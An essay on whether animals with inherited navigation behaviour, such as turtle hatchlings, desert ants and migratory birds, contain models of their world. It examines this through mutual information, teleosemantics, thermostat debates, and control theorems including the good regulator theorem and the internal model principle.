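$$I(H;C)=\sum_{h,c} p(h,c)\,\log_2\frac{p(h,c)}{p(h)\,p(c)}.$$

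Suppose we pick a hatchling at random from the two populations combined. Only two combinations of heading and coast occur, east with east and west with west, each with probability one half. If heading and coast were unrelated, each would have probability one quarter. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore 2, its logarithm is 1, and the sum is one bit. Someone who sees the hatchling swim east can infer that it came from the east coast.

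Now suppose we pick only from the eastern population. There is only one combination, with a probability of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The heading gives us no information about the coast because we already know which coast it is. Yet the hatchlings have the same nervous systems as before and reach the sea just as reliably.

The number also changes for reasons unrelated to what is inside a turtle. The table assumes that every hatchling follows its inherited heading.

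| Hatchlings compared | Bits shared by heading and coast | Share that swim out to sea |
|---|---|---|
| Both populations, in equal numbers | 1 | All |
| Both populations, nine in ten from the eastern coast | 0.47 | All |
| Eastern population only | 0 | All |
| Both populations, after someone swaps all the eggs between the coasts | 1 | None |
| Both populations, after someone deals out the eggs at random | 0 | Half |

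When the eggs are swapped, every hatchling swims the wrong way, but an observer who knows about the swap can still work out the coast from the heading, so the full bit remains. Mutual information measures how closely the heading and the coast are related, regardless of whether the animal swims the right way.

The right comparison depends on the question. Blackcaps are a real case of much the same kind. Birds from southwest Germany and eastern Austria inherit different headings, so a biologist who tests a bird of unknown origin can learn something about where it came from. A biologist who studies only the Austrian birds learns nothing about their origin from the heading. Lorenz's claim that information flows from the environment into the species also depends on a comparison. Suppose that early turtles on the eastern coast varied in heading, and the ones that swam west died. Selection made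 the headings uniform, but the coast stayed the same throughout, so heading and coast never shared any information. To say that the result carries information about the coast, we have to add that a different heading would have evolved on a different coast. That is very plausible, but it's a fact about what would have happened elsewhere.

Within a single ant's life, its home vector changes with its position as it walks, so the two share a good deal of information even if no other ant exists. Likewise, the direction in which a loggerhead hatchling swims shares information with the magnetic field around it as that field changes. But the inherited rules by which the ant adds up its steps and the hatchling turns a field into a direction stay fixed throughout, and something that never varies shares zero bits with anything. Crediting a single animal's fixed rule with information about the world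 therefore requires considering other populations, other environments or the species' past.

### Information for the zoologist and for the animal

Tree rings carry information about past climates in the sense that a scientist can infer the climate from them. Browne calls this physical information and says it requires only a lawful regularity. He contrasts it with semantic information, which is about something in the way a belief or a sentence is. A cat's carnassial teeth, which slice meat, carry physical information about what its ancestors ate, but the cat doesn't know what they ate. Browne thinks the same is true of the black sticklebacks. An ethologist can learn about a female's ancestors from her preference, but only the ethologist knows anything about them.

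Browne thinks Lorenz confused where information comes from with what it is about. The history of an instinct's genes in some ancestral environment explains why they persist, but it doesn't follow that they describe that environment. If they specify anything, it is a structure such as a tooth or a sequence of movements. A goose's movements for rolling an egg back into its nest evolved because eggs roll away, but the genes need only specify the movements. The blackcaps' heading fits this account very well, since crossbreeding averages the parents' headings as it would any other angles.

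His further argument, that instinctive behaviour involves no grasp of a goal, works less well for navigation. He says that purposeful action is marked by persistence (recovering after a disturbance) and plasticity (reaching the same goal in different ways from different starting points), and that instincts typically lack both. A goose rolling an egg may lack them. The desert ant inherited its procedure for getting home but has a good deal of both, since it returns from wherever it finds food and starts a systematic search if the nest isn't there. The ant may still not understand what it is doing, but that doesn't follow from its behaviour being innate.

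One way to attribute information to an animal itself is to ask what it does with a signal and what must be true for this to work, as the philosopher Ruth Millikan does. Her paper *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) begins with a grocery list, an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. If a shopper uses the list to decide what to buy and the bag doesn't match it, the mistake is in the bag, but if the list is a record of what the shopper has bought, the mistake is in the list. Millikan calls the first use directive and the second descriptive, and argues that some simple signals are both at once.

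Millikan's example is the call a hen makes when it finds food. The call brings the chicks to the food, and hens presumably still make it because it did so often enough in the past. That makes it directive, meaning something like "come here and eat". But it can bring the chicks to food only if there is food where the hen is, so it also means "there is food here". The call leads directly to the action, so the chicks don't have to form a belief about food, recall that they want to eat and put the two together. The honeybee's dance likewise indicates both where the nectar is and where to fly. Millikan thinks such signals are more primitive than pure descriptions or pure commands, because an animal can use a pure description only if it can also combine it with a goal.

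Millikan's account allows for mistakes, which mutual information does not. She holds that any theory of representation must explain how something can misrepresent, and she explains it by function. A signal's function is whatever effect has kept signals of that type going, and a particular signal can fail to have that effect. Signals of that type may even fail most of the time. The blink reflex often goes off unnecessarily, but evolution has kept it because it occasionally keeps something out of the eye.

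This gives a sensible result for the hatchling. When the turtle senses a field like the one off Portugal, some state in its nervous system makes it swim in a direction that is useful there. That state would mean roughly "this is the eastern side, so go this way". When a coil around a tank in Florida produces the same field, the state misdescribes where the turtle is, even though an observer who knows about the coil can predict the turtle's direction perfectly. In this sense, a hatchling can have information about its surroundings without a map or reasoning.

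But the account applies to the state that varies with the field, and not obviously to the fixed arrangement that turns a field into a direction. In Millikan's examples, behaviour varies with the environment, as when the chicks go wherever the hen finds food. A starling's heading stays the same wherever the bird is, so during the bird's life no signal varies in a way that could match anything. At most the heading is a standing instruction, and even that description fits badly, because Millikan thinks pure instructions are useful only to animals that can combine them with facts.

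Some philosophers also doubt that her category is distinctive. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that on theories like hers, which derive a representation's content from its function, every representation is both descriptive and directive. That would remove the contrast between a hen's call and a human belief. This is a problem for her classification but much less of one for the observation about hens, since the call would still work only where there is food.

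### Assumptions that nothing represents

In their work on vision, the philosophers Tyler Burge and Nico Orlandi developed an explanation that also applies to the fixed part of the arrangement. A flat disc shaded lighter at the top looks like a bump, and the same disc turned upside down looks like a dent. Psychologists often say that the visual system assumes that light comes from above. Taken literally, this would mean that something in the brain represents light as coming from above, and that the visual system uses this representation as a premise in working out the shape.

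Burge and Orlandi think this is a mistake, because the visual system doesn't have to represent the general direction of light to get from a pattern of shading to a perception of a bump. The perception represents something, but the step that produces it is just how the system works. That step gives the right answer in a world where light usually comes from above because the system evolved in that world. On this view, the assumption about light shapes the processing but isn't something the processing uses. It is part of a scientist's explanation of why the process succeeds.

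We can describe the ant's navigation in the same way. It relies on the ant's strides being the same length on the way out and the way home. The ant uses a home vector that stands for the way home, but nothing known about the ant requires a second internal item that stands for the sameness of its strides. If there were one, we might expect to be able to change it separately, or to find the ant checking it. The experiments showed neither, although they weren't designed to test for it. The ants on stilts recovered once they had also walked out on stilts, and the unchanged procedure explains this without a second item.

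Being able to describe an assumption as part of the process doesn't prove that no part of the system represents it, because a constant in a formula and a constant in a memory can have the same effect on behaviour. If biologists found a neuron in the ant whose activity encoded stride length, and the rest of the system used that activity, the assumption about stride length would be represented. Burge and Orlandi argue that behaviour fitting the world is not, by itself, evidence of such a representation.

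In *What Predictive Brains Inherit*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, Gómez-Sena takes a position between Lorenz's and theirs, keeping the word "knowledge" but giving up the claim about representation. A bacterium looking for food swims in straight runs broken by random turns, and prolongs a run when the concentration of a useful chemical is rising. It exploits the fact that food tends to lie in the direction of rising concentration, without representing a food source or computing a map. Gómez-Sena calls this embodied knowledge and attributes it to the whole organisation of the cell, since a receptor can't do anything without the machinery that responds to it. This use of "knowledge" is reasonable as long as nobody later draws conclusions that depend on the word's ordinary meaning. For example, "the turtle knows the gyre" is fine as shorthand for "the turtle's responses suit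 the gyre", but it gives no reason to expect the turtle to work out a new route through it.

### The designer's model and the thermostat's rule

The same disagreement came up unusually clearly in a 2009 online exchange about control systems. Richard Kennaway argued that a device can keep a quantity steady without containing a model of it, predicting anything or detecting what disturbs it. An ordinary thermostat turns the heating on below one temperature and off above another. It works without detecting the sun shining through the window or someone opening a door. The designer installed only a switch and a rule, but he did need a model. He had to know that the heating should come on when the room is cold, not when it is hot, and that the heater is powerful enough for the room.

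Kennaway accepted that some controllers contain models, but denied that all controllers must. He also rejected the suggestion that the thermostat has an "implicit" model, because nobody could say what this added to the fact that the thermostat works. He pointed out that a hammer suits a nail, but no one calls the hammer a model of a nail.

A commenter called SilasBarta proposed that a controller has a model of its environment if and only if the two share mutual information. Equivalently, someone who has the controller needs a shorter message to describe the environment than someone who doesn't. A thermostat has a model by this definition, because its sensor reading makes the room's temperature much easier to describe. SilasBarta thought Kennaway required too much of a model. A computer model of an aircraft is only hardware with its switches set in a certain way, and it predicts nothing until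 a person interprets the output, yet everyone calls it a model. Models also don't have to match their subjects perfectly.

These are good points against the idea that a model has to produce an explicit prediction. But the definition is far too broad. It even counts the swelling of the thermostat's plastic case, which nothing in the device responds to. Kennaway made a similar argument about the metal strip that bends as the temperature changes. He was willing to call the bend a trivial model of the temperature, but a thermometer can contain exactly the same strip without controlling anything. The rule connecting the strip to the heater makes the device a thermostat, and that rule is the device's behavior, not a model of anything.

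One of Kennaway's exercises shows that the shared information may be of little use to the device. A thermostat turns on at 20 degrees and off at 21, and a candle beside it makes it 5 degrees warmer than the room. The thermostat stays between 20 and 21 degrees, so the room settles between 15 and 16. Someone who knows about the candle can subtract 5 from the reading and get the room's exact temperature, so no information has been lost. But the thermostat can't do the subtraction, so the people in the room are cold. The thermostat is in the same position as the turtles with the swapped eggs.

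Kennaway's definition required signals inside the system that relate to one another in the same way as the corresponding properties of the outside world. This is close to Craik's "relation-structure" and to what philosophers now call structural representation. SilasBarta and others rightly objected that "corresponding" was vague. A single temperature reading corresponds to a single temperature, and it isn't obvious why one quantity is too few to count as a model.

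Others in the exchange agreed that the thermostat can't reason, but said that its rule is the stored result of someone else's reasoning. A person who reuses an earlier solution to a familiar problem still benefits from the thought that went into it, and they argued that the thermostat benefits from its designer's thought in the same way. Where there is no designer, evolution takes the designer's place. It processes evidence slowly and crudely, but it produces organisms whose rules are correlated with their surroundings.

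Kennaway replied that the finished device is "screened off" from the process that made it. This is a term from probability theory, and it makes the claim precise enough to test. Let $m$ be the mechanism inside the device, $e$ its present surroundings, $d$ the history of its design and $b$ what it does next. The claim is that

$$p(b \mid m, e, d) = p(b \mid m, e).$$

Once we know a system's mechanism and surroundings, learning its history doesn't improve our forecast of its behaviour. Two thermostats with identical parts in identical rooms will surely switch on at the same moment, even if an engineer designed one and a tinkerer assembled the other by luck. Likewise, if we know that a turtle hatchling has a mechanism for swimming east, knowing what happened to its ancestors doesn't help us predict which way it will swim.

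The mechanism can still be informative about the world. In the two-coast example, history adds nothing to our forecast once we know the heading, yet the heading still shares one bit with the coast. These facts are compatible because the first concerns what makes the turtle swim east and the second concerns what an observer can infer from its swimming east. History also remains the only explanation of why the rule suits the coast, as Kennaway accepted. On an account like Millikan's, history also helps to determine what a signal is supposed to do, so if a duplicate of the hatchling formed by chance, it would behave the same way, but there would be no standard by which its signals could be wrong.

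Kennaway has the better argument, though, about what is inside the animal. Evolution's role explains where the rule came from, but a process that uses a great deal of information can leave behind a very simple product. The first section's table of starting times, for example, left out the heating rates it was based on. If the engineer had installed those rates and a procedure for using them, the device would contain a transition model, even though he had put it there. Screening off therefore means that we have to look at the mechanism to find out whether a hard-coded system contains a model, and it doesn't support the idea that such systems can't.

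One person in the exchange asked how any of this changes what we should expect to observe. Another commenter answered that complicated behaviour no longer made them assume there was a computer inside. Kennaway had written a simulation that illustrates this, in which a six-legged robot walked over hills to find food. The robot had 44 simple controllers, each pushing harder the further some quantity was from its target, and nothing that represented the ground ahead, yet people who watched it thought it was planning a way round the slopes.

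### Being a model and having one

The neuroscientist Karl Friston would accept much of this and still use the word "model". He holds that an organism is a model of its world and doesn't merely have one, in the sense that its body, nervous system and habits together fit the regularities of the place where it lives. Anil Seth and Manos Tsakiris (2018) also distinguish being a model from having one. An organism is a model if the whole organism suits its environment, and it has a model if it contains something that stands for the environment and that it uses, for example to predict what it will sense next.

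Dawkins makes nearly the same distinction, although he uses "model" for both sides of it. In his example, a horned lizard embodies a model of the desert, and would do so even if it had no brain. By contrast, he suggests that the brain of a gull riding the wind along a cliff runs a model of the air that changes from moment to moment, and that a scientist with electrodes in the right places could follow the eddies by reading it. He puts the frog nearer to the lizard. When its eye detects a small moving object, the frog turns, hops and shoots out its tongue. Dawkins says that a frog doesn't model a scene as we would understand the word, but that the wiring of its eye embodies a prediction that food will be where the tongue goes.

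A fixed heading supports only the claim that the animal is a model, and a very thin one. The starling's heading fits the direction of its winter quarters, and a biologist could learn something about geography by comparing the headings of several populations. But if the bird relies on the heading alone during its first journey, it has no internal representation of the winter quarters to consult or correct. The ant, by contrast, has a home vector, which represents the way home, guides its walk and can be wrong. It need not represent the assumptions behind the vector, only be built to suit a world in which they hold.

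Whether an animal is a model also depends on things outside it. Selection never favoured the hybrid blackcaps' heading in their ancestors, and that heading suits no route a blackcap should take, so it's hard to see what it could make the hybrids models of. Yet they presumably hold their course in the same way as their parents. If the parents' heading makes them models of a migration route and the hybrids' heading doesn't, the difference is in the geography of Europe and the birds' evolutionary history, and studying only how the heading works inside each bird would not reveal it.

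## Does successful control prove that there is a model inside?

Several mathematical theorems connect successful control with having a model, but each defines "model" in its own way, usually more weakly than the people citing it have in mind. Psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists cite these theorems as proof that anything that controls its surroundings well enough must contain a model of them. If that were so, the ant's safe return would be enough to show that it contains a model, without the slow work of looking inside the animal to find out what its rule consists of.

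### The good regulator theorem

The best-known result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show what a brain must do to keep its owner alive. In their set-up, a disturbance $D$ acts on a system $S$, and a regulator $R$ responds. The system's state and the regulator's response together determine an outcome, $z=\psi(r,s)$. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The disturbance includes the wind and the angle at which the bird appears, the system is the bird and the gun, the regulator is in the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss.

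They measured success by the entropy of the outcome,

$$H(Z)=-\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z),$$

which is zero bits when the outcome is always the same and one bit when two outcomes are equally likely. An optimal regulator makes this number as small as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds in the same way to the same state of the system, so that its response is a function of that state, $r=h(s)$. This is all they meant by calling the regulator a model.

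Suppose a turtle is equally likely to be at the northern or the southern edge of a warm current, and can swim north or south. Swimming inwards keeps it in the current and swimming outwards takes it out.

| Rule | Stays in the current | Entropy of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South from the northern edge, north from the southern edge | Always | 0 bits |
| Always south | Half the time | 1 bit |
| A coin toss at either edge | Half the time | 1 bit |
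| North from the northern edge, south from the southern edge | Never | 0 bits |

The successful rule has to distinguish the two positions because they need different headings. To see how the proof works, imagine a turtle that always swims inwards from the southern edge but only nine times in ten from the northern one. It stays in the current 95 per cent of the time, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.29 bits. If it always swims inwards from the northern edge too, it always stays in the current and the entropy falls to zero. In general, whenever a regulator's responses to one state lead to different outcomes, favouring the more common outcome lowers the entropy, so an optimal regulator can't mix such responses.

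An optimal regulator can still mix responses that lead to the same outcome. If southwest is as good as south at the northern edge, a turtle that picks between them at random is optimal, although its heading is not a function of its position. Conant and Ashby kept one of the equivalent responses and dropped the others. They acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, and called these "unnecessarily complex". So the theorem does not cover every good regulator, despite the paper's title.

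A more serious problem arises if the turtle can instead swim east or west, and swimming east keeps it in the current from either edge. The best rule is then "always east". A function can be constant, so this heading counts as a function of the turtle's position, and the rule counts as a model of that position even though it doesn't distinguish one edge from the other. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) gives a similar example about golf. The ground slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole at whatever angle the golfer holds the putter, and the golfer always holds it at 63 degrees. By the theorem's definition, the putter's angle is a model of where the hole is.

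Even when the regulator does distinguish states, the theorem's "model" is only a policy. *good regulator theorem* (2021), a note on what the result means for reinforcement learning, points out that it gives the best action in each state but not what would follow from any other action. By that standard, the programs researchers call "model-free", which learn a policy by trial and error without a transition model, would all count as having a model.

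We therefore can't use the theorem to choose between descriptions of the animals. A hatchling that swims in a suitable direction at each place satisfies the definition, and so would a lookup table. A starling with one fixed heading satisfies it as trivially as the putter. The ant also satisfies it if its direction of travel is a function of where the nest lies, but the proof doesn't require the ant to have a home vector.

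### What a regulator has to store

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) wrote that Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen". He then looked for conditions under which a regulator really must contain something that deserves to be called a model.

He started with what the regulator can sense. The original proof lets it respond directly to the system's true state, but a turtle senses a magnetic field, not its position. Call the reading $X$. If two readings imply the same probabilities for the turtle's position, the best choice is the same after both, so the simplest optimal turtle responds to them in the same way. It behaves as if it had worked out $P(S\mid X)$, the probability of each position given the reading, and then chosen a direction. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the proof to outcomes that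 depend partly on chance, as a turtle's surely do at sea. But a table linking readings to directions would produce the same behaviour, so the turtle need not have calculated any probabilities.

Wentworth's main change was to put a delay between observing and acting. The regulator sees $X$, stores a summary $M$ of it, and later receives $Y$, which determines its task. It then acts on $M$ and $Y$ without seeing $X$ again. He also assumed that the regulator makes the best possible decisions, that limits on storage make it keep only the information it needs for them, and that there are enough possible tasks that whenever two values of $X$ imply different probabilities for the system's state, the best action differs in at least one task.

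The proof then takes two steps. If two observations imply different probabilities, some task requires different actions after them, so the regulator has to store different summaries. If they imply the same probabilities, no task requires different actions, so storing a difference would be a waste. Together these give

$$M(x)=M(x') \quad\text{if and only if}\quad P(S\mid x)=P(S\mid x').$$

The smallest sufficient summary therefore keeps exactly the distinctions that matter to the probabilities, in whatever code the regulator happens to use.

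This result fits the desert ant much better than the original theorem does. The ant gets information about its position while walking out and needs it later, whenever it finds food. Suppose one ant walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north, while another walks the same two legs in the opposite order. Both end up 5 metres from the nest in the same direction. If the ants only need to get home and are equally sure of where they are, the smallest sufficient summary is the same for both. Their home vectors are also the same, because a home vector discards the route. An ant would have to store more if it might also need to return to the corner where it turned. It would also have to store something about its uncertainty if it should search more widely after a longer walk.

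By contrast, the result doesn't require a hatchling to store anything, because the field it needs to respond to is there when it acts. The ant does have to store something, but the theorem only implies that it has a state representation. Probabilities over where the nest is now do not include what would happen after each possible action, unless we count those facts as part of the unknown state.

In the post, Wentworth replaced low entropy with high expected utility, meaning the average value of the outcome, but regarded this as a matter of taste. One commenter thought it mattered a good deal. If a city's streets tend to fill up with rubbish, a regulator that does nothing makes the outcome very predictable and so counts as good by the entropy measure, like the turtle in the last row of the table that always leaves the current. Others replied that Conant and Ashby had openly defined a regulator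 as something that keeps outcomes regular, and that a suitable choice of outcome variable can turn a problem about utility into one about entropy. The commenter still thought Conant and Ashby should have justified their choice, which seems right because their paper drew conclusions about survival.

Another commenter doubted that real artificial neural networks, whose weights summarise training data for use on later problems, face enough tasks. Training examples are rarely varied enough for every difference in the probabilities to change the best answer, so a network should keep only the information that has affected its performance. Similarly, ants have presumably evolved to perform a few important tasks, so the theorem gives us reason to expect a summary that is good enough for those tasks, not a full set of probabilities about the surroundings.

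A third objection was that $M$ does not contain the probabilities by itself. The same set of summaries can be best for several different systems, so someone who could read only the summaries couldn't tell which system the regulator was dealing with. To recover the probabilities, they would also need to know how the regulator acts on each summary in each task. Similarly, stored numbers such as 40 and 30 in an ant's home vector stand for metres east and north only because of how the ant updates them and uses them to steer. So it may be better to say that the model consists of the stored item together with the way it is updated and used.

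### Copying the disturbance

Control theory has a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham developed for linear systems in the 1970s. To eliminate an error completely, even if the details of the system it controls change somewhat, a controller must use feedback from the error and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

Suppose a draught removes heat from a room at a steady 500 watts. A controller that supplies 100 watts for every degree below the target leaves the room 5 degrees too cold, because it only heats while there is an error. Engineers can fix this with an integrator, which stores a heater setting $c$ and changes it in proportion to the error $e$:

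$$c_{t+1}=c_t+k\,e_t.$$

The setting rises while the room is too cold and, if the engineer chooses $k$ well, settles at 500 watts once the error is gone. From then on $c_{t+1}=c_t$, the same rule that a steady draught follows. If the draught rose and fell once a day, the integrator would always lag behind. To keep up, the controller would need something inside it that rose and fell with the same period. The principle doesn't apply to Kennaway's thermostat because the thermostat only keeps the temperature between two limits.

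Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, proved a version of the principle that doesn't require the system to be linear. The proof makes four assumptions: the outside process eventually determines the states of the controller and of the thing it controls; the controller succeeds perfectly, at least in the long run; outside events affect the controller only when there is an error; and the controller's states reveal the state of the outside process. Under these assumptions, while the controller succeeds, its sequence of states faithfully copies the sequence of states in the outside process.

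The integrator's setting can fairly be called a representation, since it stands for the heat loss, drives the heater, and changing it would chill the room. But the principle doesn't prove this on its own, because Thobani found systems that satisfy its conditions without seeming to model anything. One is a bicycle's suspension spring. As the bicycle rolls onto level ground, the spring's length tracks the height of the terrain, but only because the terrain is pushing on it, so the spring couldn't be removed and used to predict the next bump.

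We might answer that a proper internal model has to keep going without such a push. Thobani replies with the example of a rock that a wave throws up the beach if the wave is high, or drags down to the seabed if it is low. The waves afterwards alternate between high and low. If a regular radioactive process in the rock acts as a clock, the time and the rock's location together determine the height of the current wave. A mathematician can then group the rock's states so that they match the waves exactly. But the mathematician has to know about the waves to choose the groups, and the rock does nothing with the groups. Thobani concludes that a model's predictions must guide the behaviour of whatever has the model.

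The principle is hard to apply to the turtle or the ant. Many hatchlings leave the gyre, so they don't regulate perfectly, and the changing field keeps affecting them while they are on course. The ant's home vector changes because of the ant's own steps, whereas the principle is about copying an outside process that runs regardless of what the controller does. An animal that steered by the sun all day, allowing for its movement, would be a better candidate, because something inside the animal would have to change in step with the sun. Even then, the copy would be more like a weather forecast than a transition model, since the sun moves the same way whatever the animal does.

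### Theorems with fewer conditions

Two results from 2025 drop most of these assumptions by changing what counts as a model. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, uses algorithmic complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. He compares a record of what happens with the regulator on to one with it off, and calls the reduction in complexity $\Delta$. The regulator $R$ contains a model of the world $W$ if they share algorithmic information:

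$$M(W\!:\!R)=K(W)+K(R)-K(W,R)>0.$$

This is the number of bits someone saves by describing the two together. (Here $M$ means shared information, not a stored summary.) If we assume that shorter programs are more likely in advance, then for some constant $C$, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the record $x$ and the complexity with the regulator off, satisfies

$$P(W,R\mid x)\le C\,2^{M(W:R)-\Delta}.$$

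This upper limit halves for each bit by which the shared information falls short of $\Delta$. The result gives some mathematical support to the proposal in the 2009 exchange that a controller has a model if it makes its environment shorter to describe. Algorithmic information applies to a single animal in a single world, so the result also avoids the problem of the two coasts, where the information in a heading disappeared when we considered only one population.

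But nobody can compute $K$ in general, and the equations hold only up to corrections that depend partly on the choice of programming language. Those corrections are negligible for a large, complicated regulator, but could easily exceed the few bits in a starling's heading. The definition also doesn't require the animal to use the shared information, so Thobani's complaint applies to it.

The other result comes from a group that had already studied the internal model principle. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) showed that whenever a controller copies an outside process in the sense of that principle, an observer can describe the controller as holding beliefs about the process. These beliefs are very simple, and they change over time but never in response to a new observation. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*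 (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) then dropped the principle's assumptions and kept the idea of attributing beliefs.

In their set-up, at each time step, an agent in internal state $x$ takes the action $r(x)$. The environment goes from state $y$ to $y'$ and gives the agent a sensor reading $s$, which changes the agent's state to $u(x,s)$. An observer decides which combinations of agent and environment states are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set $Q$, a non-empty set of good combinations $(x,y)$ that the pair never leaves once it enters.

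For example, a toy ant walks away from its nest in a straight line, adding one to a count at each step, until it finds food. It then walks back, subtracting one at each step, and stops when the count reaches zero. Every combination is good except those in which the ant has stopped away from the nest. The combinations in which the count equals the true distance form a regulating set. Each step changes the count and the distance by the same amount, so they stay equal and the ant stops only at the nest.

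The observer attributes to the agent the belief that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany $x$ in the regulating set:

$$\psi(x)=\{y : (x,y)\in Q\}.$$

When its count is 7, the toy ant "believes" it is seven steps from the nest. These beliefs must also change sensibly. If the environment was in one of the states $\psi(x)$, and the agent took the action $r(x)$ and received the reading $s$, its next belief must include every state that these facts leave possible. It may include others as well, because the theory allows the agent to forget.

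The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can attribute to it beliefs that change consistently in this way, initially allow at least one possible situation, and always imply that its goal is being met. The proof is short because the two descriptions are the same thing in different notation. The beliefs defined by $Q$ change consistently exactly when every step from a combination in $Q$ leads to another combination in $Q$.

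Virgo and colleagues concede that the resulting model may be trivial. A doorstop is a good regulator of a door, but it has only one internal state, so its attributed belief is always that the door is somewhere in the regulating set. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues come in, and expect most interesting cases to lie in between. A bird with a single fixed heading is like the doorstop if we ignore its seasonal clock, because its attributed belief never changes. If a hatchling's only relevant internal state is its latest magnetic reading, its attributed belief changes with the field but doesn't combine one reading with the next. The toy ant's belief depends on its whole journey. This ordering is useful, but it doesn't come from the theorem, since all of these cases meet its conditions.

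Real animals may also not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem covers deterministic systems that stay within the good set forever. Because of storms and turbulent currents, there may be no starting point from which a real hatchling is sure never to leave the gyre. If so, it has no regulating set with that goal. Virgo and colleagues say that extending the theorem to chance events is not straightforward.

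They also concede that the model depends on an observer, who has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do and which regulating set to use. They don't think this makes the interpretation arbitrary, because the patterns that allow it are real features of how the system behaves. That is a reasonable defence of attributing to the ant a changing belief about its distance from home. If someone carries the toy ant five steps further out when its count is 7, it stops five steps short of the nest, and we can explain this by saying its belief was false.

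The defence is weaker for the rest of the model. To say how beliefs ought to change, the observer needs a full account of how the environment responds to each action, and under the theorem this can be the true account. The observer can therefore attribute a complete transition model to every good regulator, including the doorstop. The theorem also applies separately to each environment in which the agent would succeed. Desert ants judge the distance home correctly whether they walk both ways on normal legs or both ways on stilts. If we count the legs as part of the environment, we can attribute a model with a shorter stride to an ant on normal legs and one with a longer stride to an ant on stilts, although both use the same procedure to find their way home.

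## When does competent behaviour require knowledge of how the world works?

The theorems so far mostly assume success at only one fixed task, which an object as simple as a doorstop can achieve. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes reasonable success at a great variety of tasks and proves a much stronger result. If we know how such an agent would act on each task, we can calculate roughly how likely each outcome of each action is. In this section, "world model" therefore means a transition model.

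Richens and colleagues say that the agent must have *learned* this model, but their proof uses only the agent's policy, regardless of whether the agent learned it, an engineer wrote it or evolution produced it. The result could therefore apply to hard-coded behaviour that performs well enough on enough goals.

### What the agent has to be good at

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of situations and at least two actions. The next situation depends only on the present one and the action, with probabilities that never change. The agent can see exactly which situation it is in and doesn't choose at random. It must also be able to get from any situation to any other, which rules out anything irreversible, including the agent's death.

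A goal is a situation to reach or an action to take, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is its depth, $n$. Depth does not depend on distance or time. "Clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger" has a depth of three, while "eventually reach the winter quarters" has a depth of one even if the journey takes two months.

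Goals can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, the robot has to choose the option that is more likely to work.

The failure rate $\delta$ compares the agent with the best possible policy for the same goal:

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(\text{best policy succeeds}).$$

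If the best policy would succeed half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must succeed at least 40 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent stays within its failure rate for every goal up to depth $n$, although the proof needs only a small family of these goals.

### How a choice reveals a probability

The goals in that family are bets on how often an action will succeed. For example, suppose an animal jumps across a gap between two rocks and makes it seven times in ten on average. If it falls, it can climb out and try again. Its goal is to turn left or right and then jump ten times. If it turns left first, it must get across at most $k$ times, and if it turns right first, more than $k$ times.

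| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ crossings | Chance of more than $k$ crossings | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An optimal animal switches from right to left at $k=7$, so we estimate the probability of a crossing as 0.7. We only need to know which way the animal would turn first for each value of $k$, so we don't have to watch any jumps. The estimate isn't exact, because any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would put the switch in the same place. More jumps would narrow the range.

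A higher failure rate allows a wider range of switching points. An animal with a failure rate of 0.4 could still turn right at $k=7$, because 38 per cent is just over six tenths of 62 per cent. But it would have to turn right at $k=6$ and left at $k=8$, so its switching point could be off by at most one.

Richens and colleagues prove that the same method works for every transition, and that the estimate $\hat P$ of a probability $P$ satisfies

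$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The formula comes from the spread of the number of successes. In $N$ trials, the average number is $NP$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{NP(1-P)}$. The agent's switching point can't be further from the average than the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{1-\delta}$. Dividing by $N$ turns this distance into an error in the probability. Each trial uses two sub-goals and the opening move uses one, so $n=2N+1$.

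| Depth | Trials | Largest error for $P=0.5$, $\delta=0$ | Largest error for $P=0.5$, $\delta=0.5$ | Largest error for $P=0.01$, $\delta=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Less than one | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

At depth 2 the guarantee for $P=0.5$ is uninformative, since always guessing 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. By depth 201 the guarantee is quite tight. Even a very unreliable agent must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough, though with a failure rate of 0.99 the guaranteed maximum error falls to 0.05 only at depth 20,001.

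For rare events, however, the possible error at depth 201 is as large as the probability itself, as the last column shows, so an agent could meet the condition without its policy reflecting that the event ever happens. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which would matter a good deal to an animal if the one-in-a-hundred outcome were a predator.

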